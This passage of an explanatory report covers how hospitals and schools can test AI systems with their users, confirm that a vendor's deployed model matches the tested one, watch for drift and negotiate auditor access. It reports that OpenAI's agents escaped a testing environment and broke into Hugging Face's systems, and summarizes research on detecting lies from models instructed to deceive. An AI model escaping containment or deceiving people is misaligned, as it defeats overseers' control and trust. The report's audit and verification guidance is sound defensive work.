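| The participant names one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People who used the models were worse at naming a condition than people who didn't, and no better at choosing what to do. The table shows two places where information got lost. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. And even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, a third of them correct, and the conditions participants chose were not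 much more likely to be correct.

Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions had almost no relation to how well their users did. When the researchers replaced the participants with models that played patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people.

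The participants were acting, and somebody with a real headache might describe it more carefully or take the advice more seriously. The models were also old by the time *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026. Newer ones may ask better questions, which would help users supply the missing details. But the tested models could already give the right answer in about 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge alone could not have closed most of the gap. A developer that claims to have closed the gap should repeat the experiment with its current model.

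### AI tutors

A tutor can also give good answers without helping the person who asks. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. During maths practice, some classes used only their books and notes, some used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and some used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. All the classes then took an exam without AI.

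| | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

A school that looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots worked very well. Pupils with the plain chatbot probably scored lower on the exam because they used it to get answers and so practised less. They didn't think they had learned less, so the school couldn't have relied on them to notice the problem. The hints seem to have prevented this harm, but the exam showed no benefit from them.

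Other trials have been more encouraging. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a GPT-4 tutor with well-taught physics classes at Harvard. The 194 students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, but they took the tests right after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered by the end of term.

Google and the maths-teaching company Eedi tested Google's LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils at UK secondary schools in 2025. Human tutors checked each message before the pupil saw it, and they approved about three-quarters with little or no change. Pupils who had this help solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those with human tutors alone. The result is promising, but the developer helped run the trial, and the trial didn't test how LearnLM would perform in a school that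 let pupils use it unsupervised.

GPT-4, which was several generations old by late 2026, got many of the Turkish school's problems wrong. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which should improve its explanations. But a pupil who copies from it will also hand in nearly perfect practice work, so practice scores may now be an even worse measure of learning.

### Testing the person as well as the model

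A buyer should test what people do with these systems as well as what the models write.

| | Testing the model | Testing the person who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | Compare the draft with the recording | Compare the note the doctor signed with the recording |
| Health chatbot | Mark its reply to a written case | See what people decide to do after using it |
| AI tutor | Mark its explanations | Set an exam without the tutor, some weeks later |

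Sellers of AI scribes often point out that a doctor reviews every note. A hospital can test how well this review catches errors. The 31 doctors in the Davis pilot used the scribe for 7,545 notes in two months. If 5.3% of all the drafts had a serious error, as in the sample that Taylor and colleagues report on, about 400 drafts did. If the doctors corrected 90% of these errors, about 40 remained in patients' records, and if they corrected half, about 200 did. The pilot didn't measure how many errors the doctors corrected. They left 15% of the drafts unchanged, which could mean that those drafts were good or that nobody read them carefully. To find out, a hospital could ask doctors to review drafts from simulated consultations, with a few planted errors, in the time they would normally have.

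Testing the model alone is still useful because it shows where to look when the combined result is bad. If the drafts are full of errors, the hospital needs a better scribe. If the drafts are good but doctors miss the remaining errors, the hospital may need to give them more time, or have the software highlight every drug, dose and allergy for them to confirm.

A school district can run the most useful test of a tutor without much money. If it has 20 similar classes and can afford the tutor for ten of them this term, it can choose the ten at random and compare all 20 on an exam they were already going to take. With so few classes, the district will detect only a fairly large difference. It should repeat the comparison if the company changes the model.

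## Confirming that the system in use is the one that was tested

A school district can't retest an AI tutor after a model change it doesn't know about. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can replace it overnight without telling anyone, and other parts of the system can change too.

### What can change

| Change | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The seller retrains the model or swaps in a cheaper one | Different answers to the same questions |
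| Precision | The seller stores each weight with fewer digits to save money | Slightly different wording, which may take hundreds of answers to detect |
| Hidden instructions | The seller adds "keep replies short" to the text it sends with every question | Different style or content from the same weights |
| Threshold | The software alerts nurses above 65 instead of 60 | The same scores, but fewer alerts |
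| Local retraining | A hospital refits a score to its own patients, as Epic recommends for its sepsis model | Different scores at that hospital only |
| Input data | The laboratory starts to report lactate in another unit | The same scores on stored test records, but different ones for live patients |

No single check catches all six. Comparing the weights with an earlier copy misses a new hidden instruction, and rerunning old test records misses a change at the laboratory.

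### Contract terms

The cheapest protection is a contract that names the version the hospital tested. It can require the seller to keep that version available for a fixed period, print the version number on every output, and give 60 days' notice of any change of the kinds listed in the first four rows of the table. The hospital can then test the new version before it switches. The contract should allow urgent security repairs without the 60-day wait, as long as the seller reports them promptly.

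A notice clause works only if the seller is honest and knows about the change. A company that sells an AI scribe may rent the underlying model from another company, so the clause should cover that company's changes too. Without such terms, buyers may be told very little. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that ran Meta's open-weight Llama models for customers and found that only two had disclosed technical shortcuts that could alter the answers.

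### File fingerprints

A hospital that holds the software on its own computers can check the files itself. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. If someone changes a threshold in the file from 60 to 65, the whole fingerprint changes, and nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The hospital records the fingerprints on the day of the test and recalculates them every month to check that they match, which takes seconds or minutes and costs almost nothing.

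To confirm that its system is the one that was tested, a hospital needs to compare fingerprints of every file that affects the output, including the settings and any hidden instructions. Matching fingerprints show that the files on the disk are the same as the tested ones, but they don't show that the computer is running those files. If the seller runs the model on its own computers and sends the hospital a fingerprint, the hospital is still relying on the seller's assurance.

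### Rerunning fixed cases

A buyer without the files can store a set of test cases and rerun them every month. For a simple score, the results should match exactly. For the short sepsis program in the section on source code, 16 made-up patients can cover every combination of conditions and reveal any change in the points. But they would not reveal a change in the heart-rate cut-off from 100 to 110 unless one of them had a heart rate between those values. The hospital should therefore add patients just above and just below each cut-off.

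Checking for an exact match between outputs doesn't work for systems that write text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that online language models can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used this setting to put 100 questions to several online services and to their own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

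The hospital therefore has to mark the answers and compare the scores. If a chatbot's share of acceptable answers falls from 90% to 80%, a set of about 200 independent questions has an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant drop. Smaller drops take many more questions to detect. Cai and colleagues found that one Llama model scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test, and 77.8% when its weights were stored in 8 bits each. Detecting that difference would take roughly 250,000 questions per run. A hospital may not care about a difference that small, as long as the questions resemble its own work.

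Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. The models that Cai and colleagues tested could usually name their family and maker, but they reliably answered fewer than 5% of questions about technical details such as size. A hidden instruction could also make a model give another company's name. A dishonest seller could recognise known test questions and send only those to the original model, so the hospital should keep its questions private and mix them in with ordinary use.

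### Comparing answers statistically

Gao and colleagues compare two collections of answers to see whether the same model could have produced both. One collection comes from the online service and the other from a reference copy that the tester trusts. The test measures how similar answers are within each collection and between the two:

difference = similarity within the first + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between them

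For example, suppose the reference copy answers a question with "take two tablets daily" and "take two tablets nightly", and the service answers with "take one tablet daily" and "take one tablet nightly". Within each pair, three of the four words match. When an answer from one pair is compared with an answer from the other, one or two words match, averaging 1.5. The difference is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. If both pairs came from the same model, the difference would be close to zero on average.

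To decide whether a difference is too large to be chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random collections, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the system has changed. When the system has not changed, the tester will still reach this conclusion about 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues collected 250 short answers from each source, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts. They tried the test on models with reduced precision or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written), and the median chance of detecting these changes was 77.4%. The test also usually detected further training, and it nearly always detected a completely different model. It was less reliable at telling apart models from the same family, with a 75% chance of distinguishing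 the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-weight version.

They then tested 31 online Llama services, for less than $1 per test. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as a different model's answers would. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The team says it did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

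The reference answers can also come from the same service at an earlier date, which makes the method useful for closed models, where a hospital can't get a reference copy. The hospital can save 250 answers on the day of its main test and compare them with another 250 each month. A match gives some evidence that the model is still the one the hospital tested, but it doesn't show that the seller provided the promised model in the first place. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 monthly tests is 46%. A 1% rate cuts this to 11%, but the test will miss more real changes.

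### Where statistical comparison fails

A seller can hide a substitution by making it only some of the time. Cai and colleagues found that when a service used an 8-bit version of the model for a fifth of its answers, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no higher than its false alarm rate.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise because it sends the service 100 ordinary prompts, each only once. The tester also gets 100 answers to each prompt from a reference copy of the model, and ranks the service's answer against them by how unusual its wording is for the reference model. If the service's answer is more unusual than 93 of the 100, its rank is 0.93. The ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the service and the reference copy run the same model, so ranks that bunch together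 show that the two differ in some way.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over every level of substitution, from none of the answers to all of them.

| What the seller did | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Added hidden instructions that remove safeguards | 86% to 90% |
| Stored the weights in 4 bits | 39% to 64% |
| Stored the weights in 8 bits | 5% to 13% |

Results differed for 8-bit models. Gao and colleagues detected them fairly well, but the other two teams mostly missed them. Sample size may explain part of the difference. When Zhu and colleagues ran Gao's test for comparison, they used 100 answers of up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Gao and colleagues had used 250 answers of up to 50 tokens.

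An honest seller can also fail the test. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, and Gao's test flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged it 21% of the time. A failed test is therefore a reason to question the seller but not enough to accuse it of fraud. A pass is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's test on unofficial resellers of well-known models and found several that didn't match the official service, but warns that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is faithful.

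### Reproducible builds

Statistical tests need no help from the seller, but the stronger methods, which try to prove exactly which software ran, do. A reproducible build links the source code an inspector read to the program file the hospital runs. Normally, two people who build the same code get slightly different files, because the build tools insert the date or arrange parts in a different order. In a reproducible build, the developer removes these differences, so anyone with the same code and tools gets an identical file with the same fingerprint.

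An inspector who reads the code and rebuilds the program can tell the hospital which fingerprint to expect. The hospital still has to trust the inspector. It also has to trust the build tools, which could insert the same hidden fault into every copy. The developer does most of the work by removing differences between builds, and each rebuild after that takes mainly computer time. Training involves random choices that make learned weights hard to reproduce, so the inspector instead records a fingerprint of the weights that the hospital tested.

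### Attestation by a chip

Hardware attestation adds evidence about what a computer is actually running. The chip maker gives each chip a secret key, which the chip uses to sign statements about the software it has loaded into a protected area. A check goes like this:

1. The hospital sends the seller's machine a new random number.
2. The machine calculates fingerprints of the program and weights in the protected area.
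3. The chip signs the fingerprints together with the random number.
4. The hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's public records and compares the fingerprints with those from the day of the test.

The random number stops the seller from reusing an old statement. Cai and colleagues point out that the buyer now has to trust the chip maker instead of the seller. The buyer also has to know what the fingerprints refer to, so Cai and colleagues recommend open-source software for running the model and a way to verify the fingerprint of the model's weights. The statement covers hidden instructions and thresholds only if the machine fingerprints them too.

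Attestation need not slow a system much. On one NVIDIA H100 chip, Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss of speed when the machine handled one request at a time, but only 3% when it handled 64 at once. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of chip. For the newer B200 chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports losses of 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard settings. A seller that refuses attestation because it is too slow may only need to change its settings.

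### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The seller first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that ties the seller to one set of weights. For each answer, the seller then produces a proof that the committed model gave that answer to the question asked. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof, and no chip maker has to vouch for it.

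Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. A neural network mostly multiplies grids of numbers. Suppose a server claims that the grid A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), times the grid B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives the grid C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Instead of repeating the multiplication, the checker picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (3, 1), and calculates

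B × r = (21, 29)

A × (21, 29) = (79, 179)

C × r = (79, 179)

The last two results agree, so the answer passes. If the server had written 51 instead of 50, C × r would be (79, 180) and the check would fail. For grids with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 75 million multiplications, while multiplying the grids the ordinary way takes 125 billion. Zero-knowledge proofs of AI models use more elaborate random checks, which also cover the steps between multiplications and keep the weights hidden.

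The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites earlier systems that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, or 2,646 seconds per token for one with 7 billion. In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check it in about 20 seconds. Running the model with proofs costs about 72 times as much as running it normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

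That speed comes from processing 24 requests together. *Maverick* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt. It proposes a way to check the same model that requires less computation. The server does no extra work, but the user has to store 3.3 gigabytes of data, including part of the model itself.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard, but that a reply cut short would still pass. Solberg's own system, also called Sable, proves the whole reply, including where it stops. It took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights, at a cost of 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times as long as it takes to calculate the same tokens. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000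 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits only open-weight models.

Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picked the same next token as the original 86% of the time. A hospital that wants proofs would have to test the whole-number version, because that is the one it would use for patients.

The hospital needs proofs for only a sample of the replies. If the seller substitutes another model for 5% of replies, proofs of 60 randomly chosen replies have a 95% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). At Sable's price, 60 proofs of 4,096 tokens would cost less than $4. The hospital has to choose the 60 after it receives the replies, or the seller could use the right model only for those.

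### What a perfect proof leaves open

| | What goes in | What comes out | Who must still be trusted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Source code and exact build tools | A program file with a known fingerprint | The inspector and the makers of the tools | Mostly the developer's time |
| Attestation | A random number and the expected fingerprints | A signed statement of what is running | The chip maker | 1% to 3% of speed at best |
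| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment, a question and an answer | A proof that the committed model gave the answer | Whoever wrote the checking program | About 72 to 94 times the normal running cost |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs could protect users against a routing service or an attacker secretly swapping the model. The proofs can't show that the committed model is the one somebody tested. The tester should therefore ask for proofs of some answers during the test, and the hospital should later insist on the same commitment. The checking program can also contain mistakes. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve's developers don't promise that their paper, their computer-checked protocol and their running code all agree.

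None of these methods shows that a model is good. If a model that marks essays takes points off for dialect, every mark it gives can still have a valid proof. A proof also covers only the text the model received, so if the seller adds hidden instructions to a patient's question, the hospital needs to see the complete text to know what was proved.

Zero-knowledge proofs are still too new and expensive for most hospitals and schools to demand for routine use. A large buyer can reasonably request attestation when it signs a contract for a model that runs on the seller's computers. A small buyer can still get a named version, save its answers to a set of test questions, and compare them with new answers every month.

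### When the patients or pupils change

A model can become less accurate without changing, because the people it assesses have changed. This is called drift. The sepsis program adds 14 points for a fever, so during a flu outbreak it will flag more patients who don't have sepsis. If the hospital in the first section still gets 80 true alerts a month but its false alerts rise from 90 to 150, the PPV falls from 47% to 35%. Essay markers can drift too, for example if pupils learn that longer essays get higher marks and start padding theirs.

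A hospital can watch for drift with two monthly counts. The number of flagged patients is available at once. In the example, the software normally flags 170 of 1,000 patients. If only chance varied, the standard deviation would be

√(1,000 × 0.17 × 0.83) ≈ 12

The hospital could investigate if the count is more than three standard deviations from normal, meaning below 135 or above 205. The flu outbreak, with 230 flagged patients, would trigger an investigation. Real monthly counts vary by more than chance, so the hospital should widen the limits if the past year's counts varied more than this.

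The number of alerts can look normal while the software misses more cases. In a month with 100 sepsis cases, if the software's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, the hospital will see only ten fewer alerts. The hospital therefore also needs doctors to review charts, including some from patients the software didn't flag, and estimate how many cases the software caught. If they can identify all 100, the hospital then has to choose how many the software may miss before somebody investigates.

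| Alarm if the software caught | False alarms when sensitivity is still 80% | Chance of an alarm in a month when sensitivity is 70% | Average wait for that alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 or fewer of 100 | 2% of months | 62% | 1.6 months |
| 67 or fewer of 100 | 0.2% of months | 29% | 3.5 months |

The limit of 71 seems the better choice because it reveals a real problem two months sooner and leads to only about one unnecessary investigation every four years. A small hospital that needs months to collect 100 cases should rely more on the number of alerts and on staff complaints. A school system can apply the same rule after each exam. If its essay marker normally gives the same mark as a teacher on 70% of essays, the school system could investigate when 261 or fewer marks match in a random sample of 400 essays.

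When an alarm goes off, the hospital should first rerun its stored test patients. If their scores have changed, the software has changed. If the scores are the same, the cause is probably in the patients or the data, and the hospital should then compare each input with its values from earlier months. An average lactate nine times as high as last month's almost certainly means that the laboratory has changed its units.

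The software's measured accuracy can also fall partly because staff act on its alerts early enough to prevent sepsis. Reading the charts of flagged patients who didn't develop sepsis can help doctors distinguish prevented cases from false alarms.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

The usual response to drift is to retrain the model, which produces a new version that nobody has tested at the hospital. In the US, a change to an AI medical device may also require a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get some future changes approved in advance. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

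For example, the maker of a sepsis device might plan to retrain it every six months on data from recent patients. The plan could allow an update only if sensitivity stays at or above 80% and specificity at or above 90% on a fixed set of test patients. The maker could release an update that met these conditions without a new application, but would need one to extend the device to children if the plan covered only adults.

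The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a final version from August 2025 that replaced one from December 2024. It also sets out which labelling duties apply and when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the agency's priorities for 2026 include completing a separate guidance document that would cover medical devices in general.

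Most makers of AI devices were not using these plans between 2023 and 2025, according to a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The researchers call this a missed opportunity to improve the devices. The plans also don't apply to software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a medical device, including essay markers.

A plan makes updates more orderly, but it also lets a device change several times without another full review. In the sepsis example, the maker would test each update on its own fixed set of patients, who may be quite different from the hospital's. A hospital that buys such a device should ask to see the permitted changes and the pass marks, and require notice of every update. It can then run each new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks before switching, and set new limits for its monthly counts.

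## Deciding how much access an auditor needs

A hospital can compare the old and new versions of a sepsis score using only their outputs. Finding out why the new version ranks some patients lower may require much more access, which the developer may refuse to give. A hospital that hires an auditor should work out beforehand what access would answer its question, because negotiations can be slow and some kinds of access help less than expected.

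### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access. Two of them appeared in the first section: black-box access to inputs and outputs, and white-box access to the weights and internal calculations. With white-box access, the auditor can also train the model further to see what changes. The other two kinds are new:

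- With grey-box access, the auditor sees the outputs and some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor gets information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as source code, training data, documents and the results of internal tests.

Black-, grey- and white-box access are increasing levels of access to a model, but outside-the-box access is separate from them. An auditor can have the developer's documents without being able to run the model, or have the weights without knowing whose records the developer used to train it.

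Other writers define the levels of access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts further training of the model as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an organisation that runs someone else's model and holds its logs, instructions and settings but not its weights, as many hospitals do. An audit contract should therefore list the files and functions the auditor will get instead of using a label such as "grey-box".

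### The argument over black-box audits

Most outside evaluations give the evaluator only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Casper and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist whose company audits algorithms, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (February 2024) on her blog, mathbabe, answering their five objections in turn.

| Objection to black-box audits | O'Neil's reply |
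|---|---|
| They cover too few of the possible inputs to give a general understanding | Her audits use all the historical data she can get, so they show how the system treated real people |
| They can't examine the parts of a system separately | An audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where |
| They can mislead, because a system may pass a test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
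| They explain individual decisions unreliably | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
| They give little help with repairs | Repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who made them would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil is right that an auditor can find harm without seeing inside the system. Her example is a score from Optum, a US health company. The study behind it, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. An auditor could have found this with only the scores and the patients' health records.

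Explaining the gap required more information. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could establish this because they knew what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict. Without such information, they write, outsiders can only guess at the cause. Nobody needed the weights, since the developer could have said in one sentence what the algorithm predicted. Knowing this would also have helped an auditor find the problem. An auditor who compared the scores only with later costs might have found little wrong, because the score was predicting costs.

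O'Neil's claim that the reasoning doesn't matter is harder to accept. The pneumonia network in the first section could have passed many tests on historical records, and only someone who saw how it treated asthma would have noticed the danger.

Historical records also contain few examples of rare failures. If an auditor reads 10,000 past conversations with a health chatbot and finds no dangerous advice, the rule of three puts the rate below about 3 in 10,000. There could still be up to 300 dangerous replies in a million conversations. White-box access helps an auditor find such failures more efficiently, because the auditor can calculate which small changes to a question make a bad answer more likely.

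Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the two sides are considering different systems. O'Neil audits software that makes the same kind of decision about many people, so past decisions are a good guide to future ones. Casper and colleagues draw many of their examples from image and language models, which must handle almost any input. One example is a chatbot that might adjust its answers to the user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect answers and look for a pattern. A tester with white-box access can try to infer from the model's internal calculations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If this can't be done, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers. Otherwise, the tester has a reason to run more black-box tests, since the calculations can contain information about the user's politics that doesn't affect the answers.

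O'Neil has a good point about conflicts of interest, but buyers can't repair a closed model themselves. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied software that predicts which college students are at risk of dropping out. They built a stand-in for a vendor's model from 168,550 student records at an Ontario college, then tried six ways to make its results fairer without opening it. The adjustments moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the gaps, and two favoured groups that were already better off. The study covers one college and doesn't test a real vendor's model. Even so, the buyer's contract should require the seller to investigate and correct any fault an audit finds.

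Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. They also ask when an auditor needs more.

### How much each kind of access helps

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) have since measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They built simulated auditors and varied how much of a model each one could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. Each auditor was a small neural network trained on examples with known answers, and they used the network's size as the measure of computing power.

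A neural network calculates in layers, each using the numbers from the one before. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the raw score or probabilities behind the answer, then the internal layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

| Question for the auditor | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the gap between two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and more computing power |
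| Are the answers that the developer reports genuine? | 1,500 small classifiers | More access |
| Is this reply a lie? | Four language models | Access to one internal layer |

(A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, in this study two.)

The auditors' errors in estimating the gap between two groups were on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries usually cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor had enough computing power to use them. More computing power cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees the outputs already has the right kind of information and mainly needs more of it.

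Access mattered far more when the auditor had to judge whether the answers a developer reported were genuine. Auditors who saw only final predictions did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of how many queries they made or how much computing power they had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the AUROC to about 0.69. With this extra access, more queries also helped, but only up to about 100 per model.

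A hospital can often avoid this problem by having the auditor run the cases instead of accepting the developer's file of answers. If the model runs on the developer's computers, attestation or a zero-knowledge proof would be better evidence than an AUROC of 0.69.

Goyal and colleagues studied lie detection using existing transcripts from four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

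| What the auditor saw | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

(The 0.73 is calculated from the reported gain of 0.17.)

An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals did slightly worse than one with 100 transcripts and a single internal layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. The value of access also depended on the model. An auditor who saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. A rule about access that suits one model could therefore be wrong for another.

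The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as a model's false claim that it doesn't know an answer. With the most transcripts and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and the detectors for two of the models did no better than chance on one kind of lie. Training on more transcripts often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors learned details specific to the familiar ones. A hospital testing a health chatbot would do better to check its advice against medical facts, because a wrong dose is equally dangerous whether or not the right one appeared in the model's internal calculations.

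These figures aren't reliable exchange rates for a real negotiation. The small classifiers had only five inputs and were trained on artificial data, while a real sepsis score may use dozens of inputs from messy records. The audits were simulations in which the researchers already knew the right answers. For the group gap, they could train each auditor on more than 1,000 similar models, which no hospital's auditor will have. The charts behind the group-gap figures also show the best of 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt should expect larger errors. Goyal and colleagues caution that their three tasks don't represent every audit.

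### Measuring the gap between two groups

A hospital or school is more likely to commission a comparison of two groups than a lie detector, and it can work out in advance how many people the comparison needs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the two groups that the software flags, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people tested. Then

gap = |p₁ − p₂|

and the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

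The two terms under the root are the chance errors from the two groups. They are largest when the software flags half of each group. With 100 people per group, the margin is then

1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.139

or about 14 percentage points. With 2,500 per group, it is 0.028, or about 3 points.

Suppose a district's software flags 30 of 100 English learners for a remedial class and 20 of 100 other pupils. The gap is 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is 12, so the software might treat the two groups alike. If it instead flags 750 of 2,500 English learners and 500 of 2,500 other pupils, the gap is still 10 points but the margin of error is only 2.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

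A small audit will also nearly always find some gap. If the software flags exactly half of each group in the long run, an auditor who tests 100 people per group will still measure a gap of nearly 6 percentage points on average, because the formula counts chance differences as a gap whichever group is ahead.

The margin of error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 2,500 pupils in one group and 100 in the other, it is about 10 points, and adding a million pupils to the larger group would barely change it. A district with few English learners could pool its results with other districts that use the same version.

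The auditor needs records from real people in both groups. Changing only the group on stored records, as the tester in the first section changed only the insurer, would avoid this work, but McConvey and colleagues point out that other entries, such as postal code and first language, can also indicate a person's group.

A gap in alerts between groups isn't necessarily unfair. Older patients should get more sepsis alerts if more of them develop sepsis. The auditor can use the same formula to compare sensitivity among patients who had sepsis and false alarm rates among those who didn't. McConvey and colleagues cite proofs that when a condition is more common in one group, no method can equalise the alerts and the error rates and also make each score mean the same risk in both groups. Before the audit starts, the hospital has to decide which gap matters most.

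### Why developers refuse access, and what can be done

Developers are reluctant to admit auditors, as they are to publish their systems, because doing so could expose trade secrets and private records. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who copies the weights benefits without paying for that work. Even black-box access carries some risk, because people can use it to extract training data or to train an imitation of the model. Developers might also have reasons that deserve less sympathy, such as keeping training data secret to avoid copyright claims or refusing an audit because it could expose poor performance.

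A developer can insist on terms that leave an auditor with very little access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

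Casper and colleagues describe forms of supervised access that would let an auditor study a model without taking a copy. The auditor can prepare analyses on a mock model with mock data, and the developer can then run them on its own computers and return only the results. For closer work, the auditor can use a secure room at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit the sites they check.

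A contract can give the auditor confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. The developer's own staff already know its secrets and sometimes leave for competitors, so an auditor under such a contract isn't obviously a greater risk than they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes "clean teams", whose members can see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. A hospital group that develops its own prediction software could use such a team to audit a rival's.

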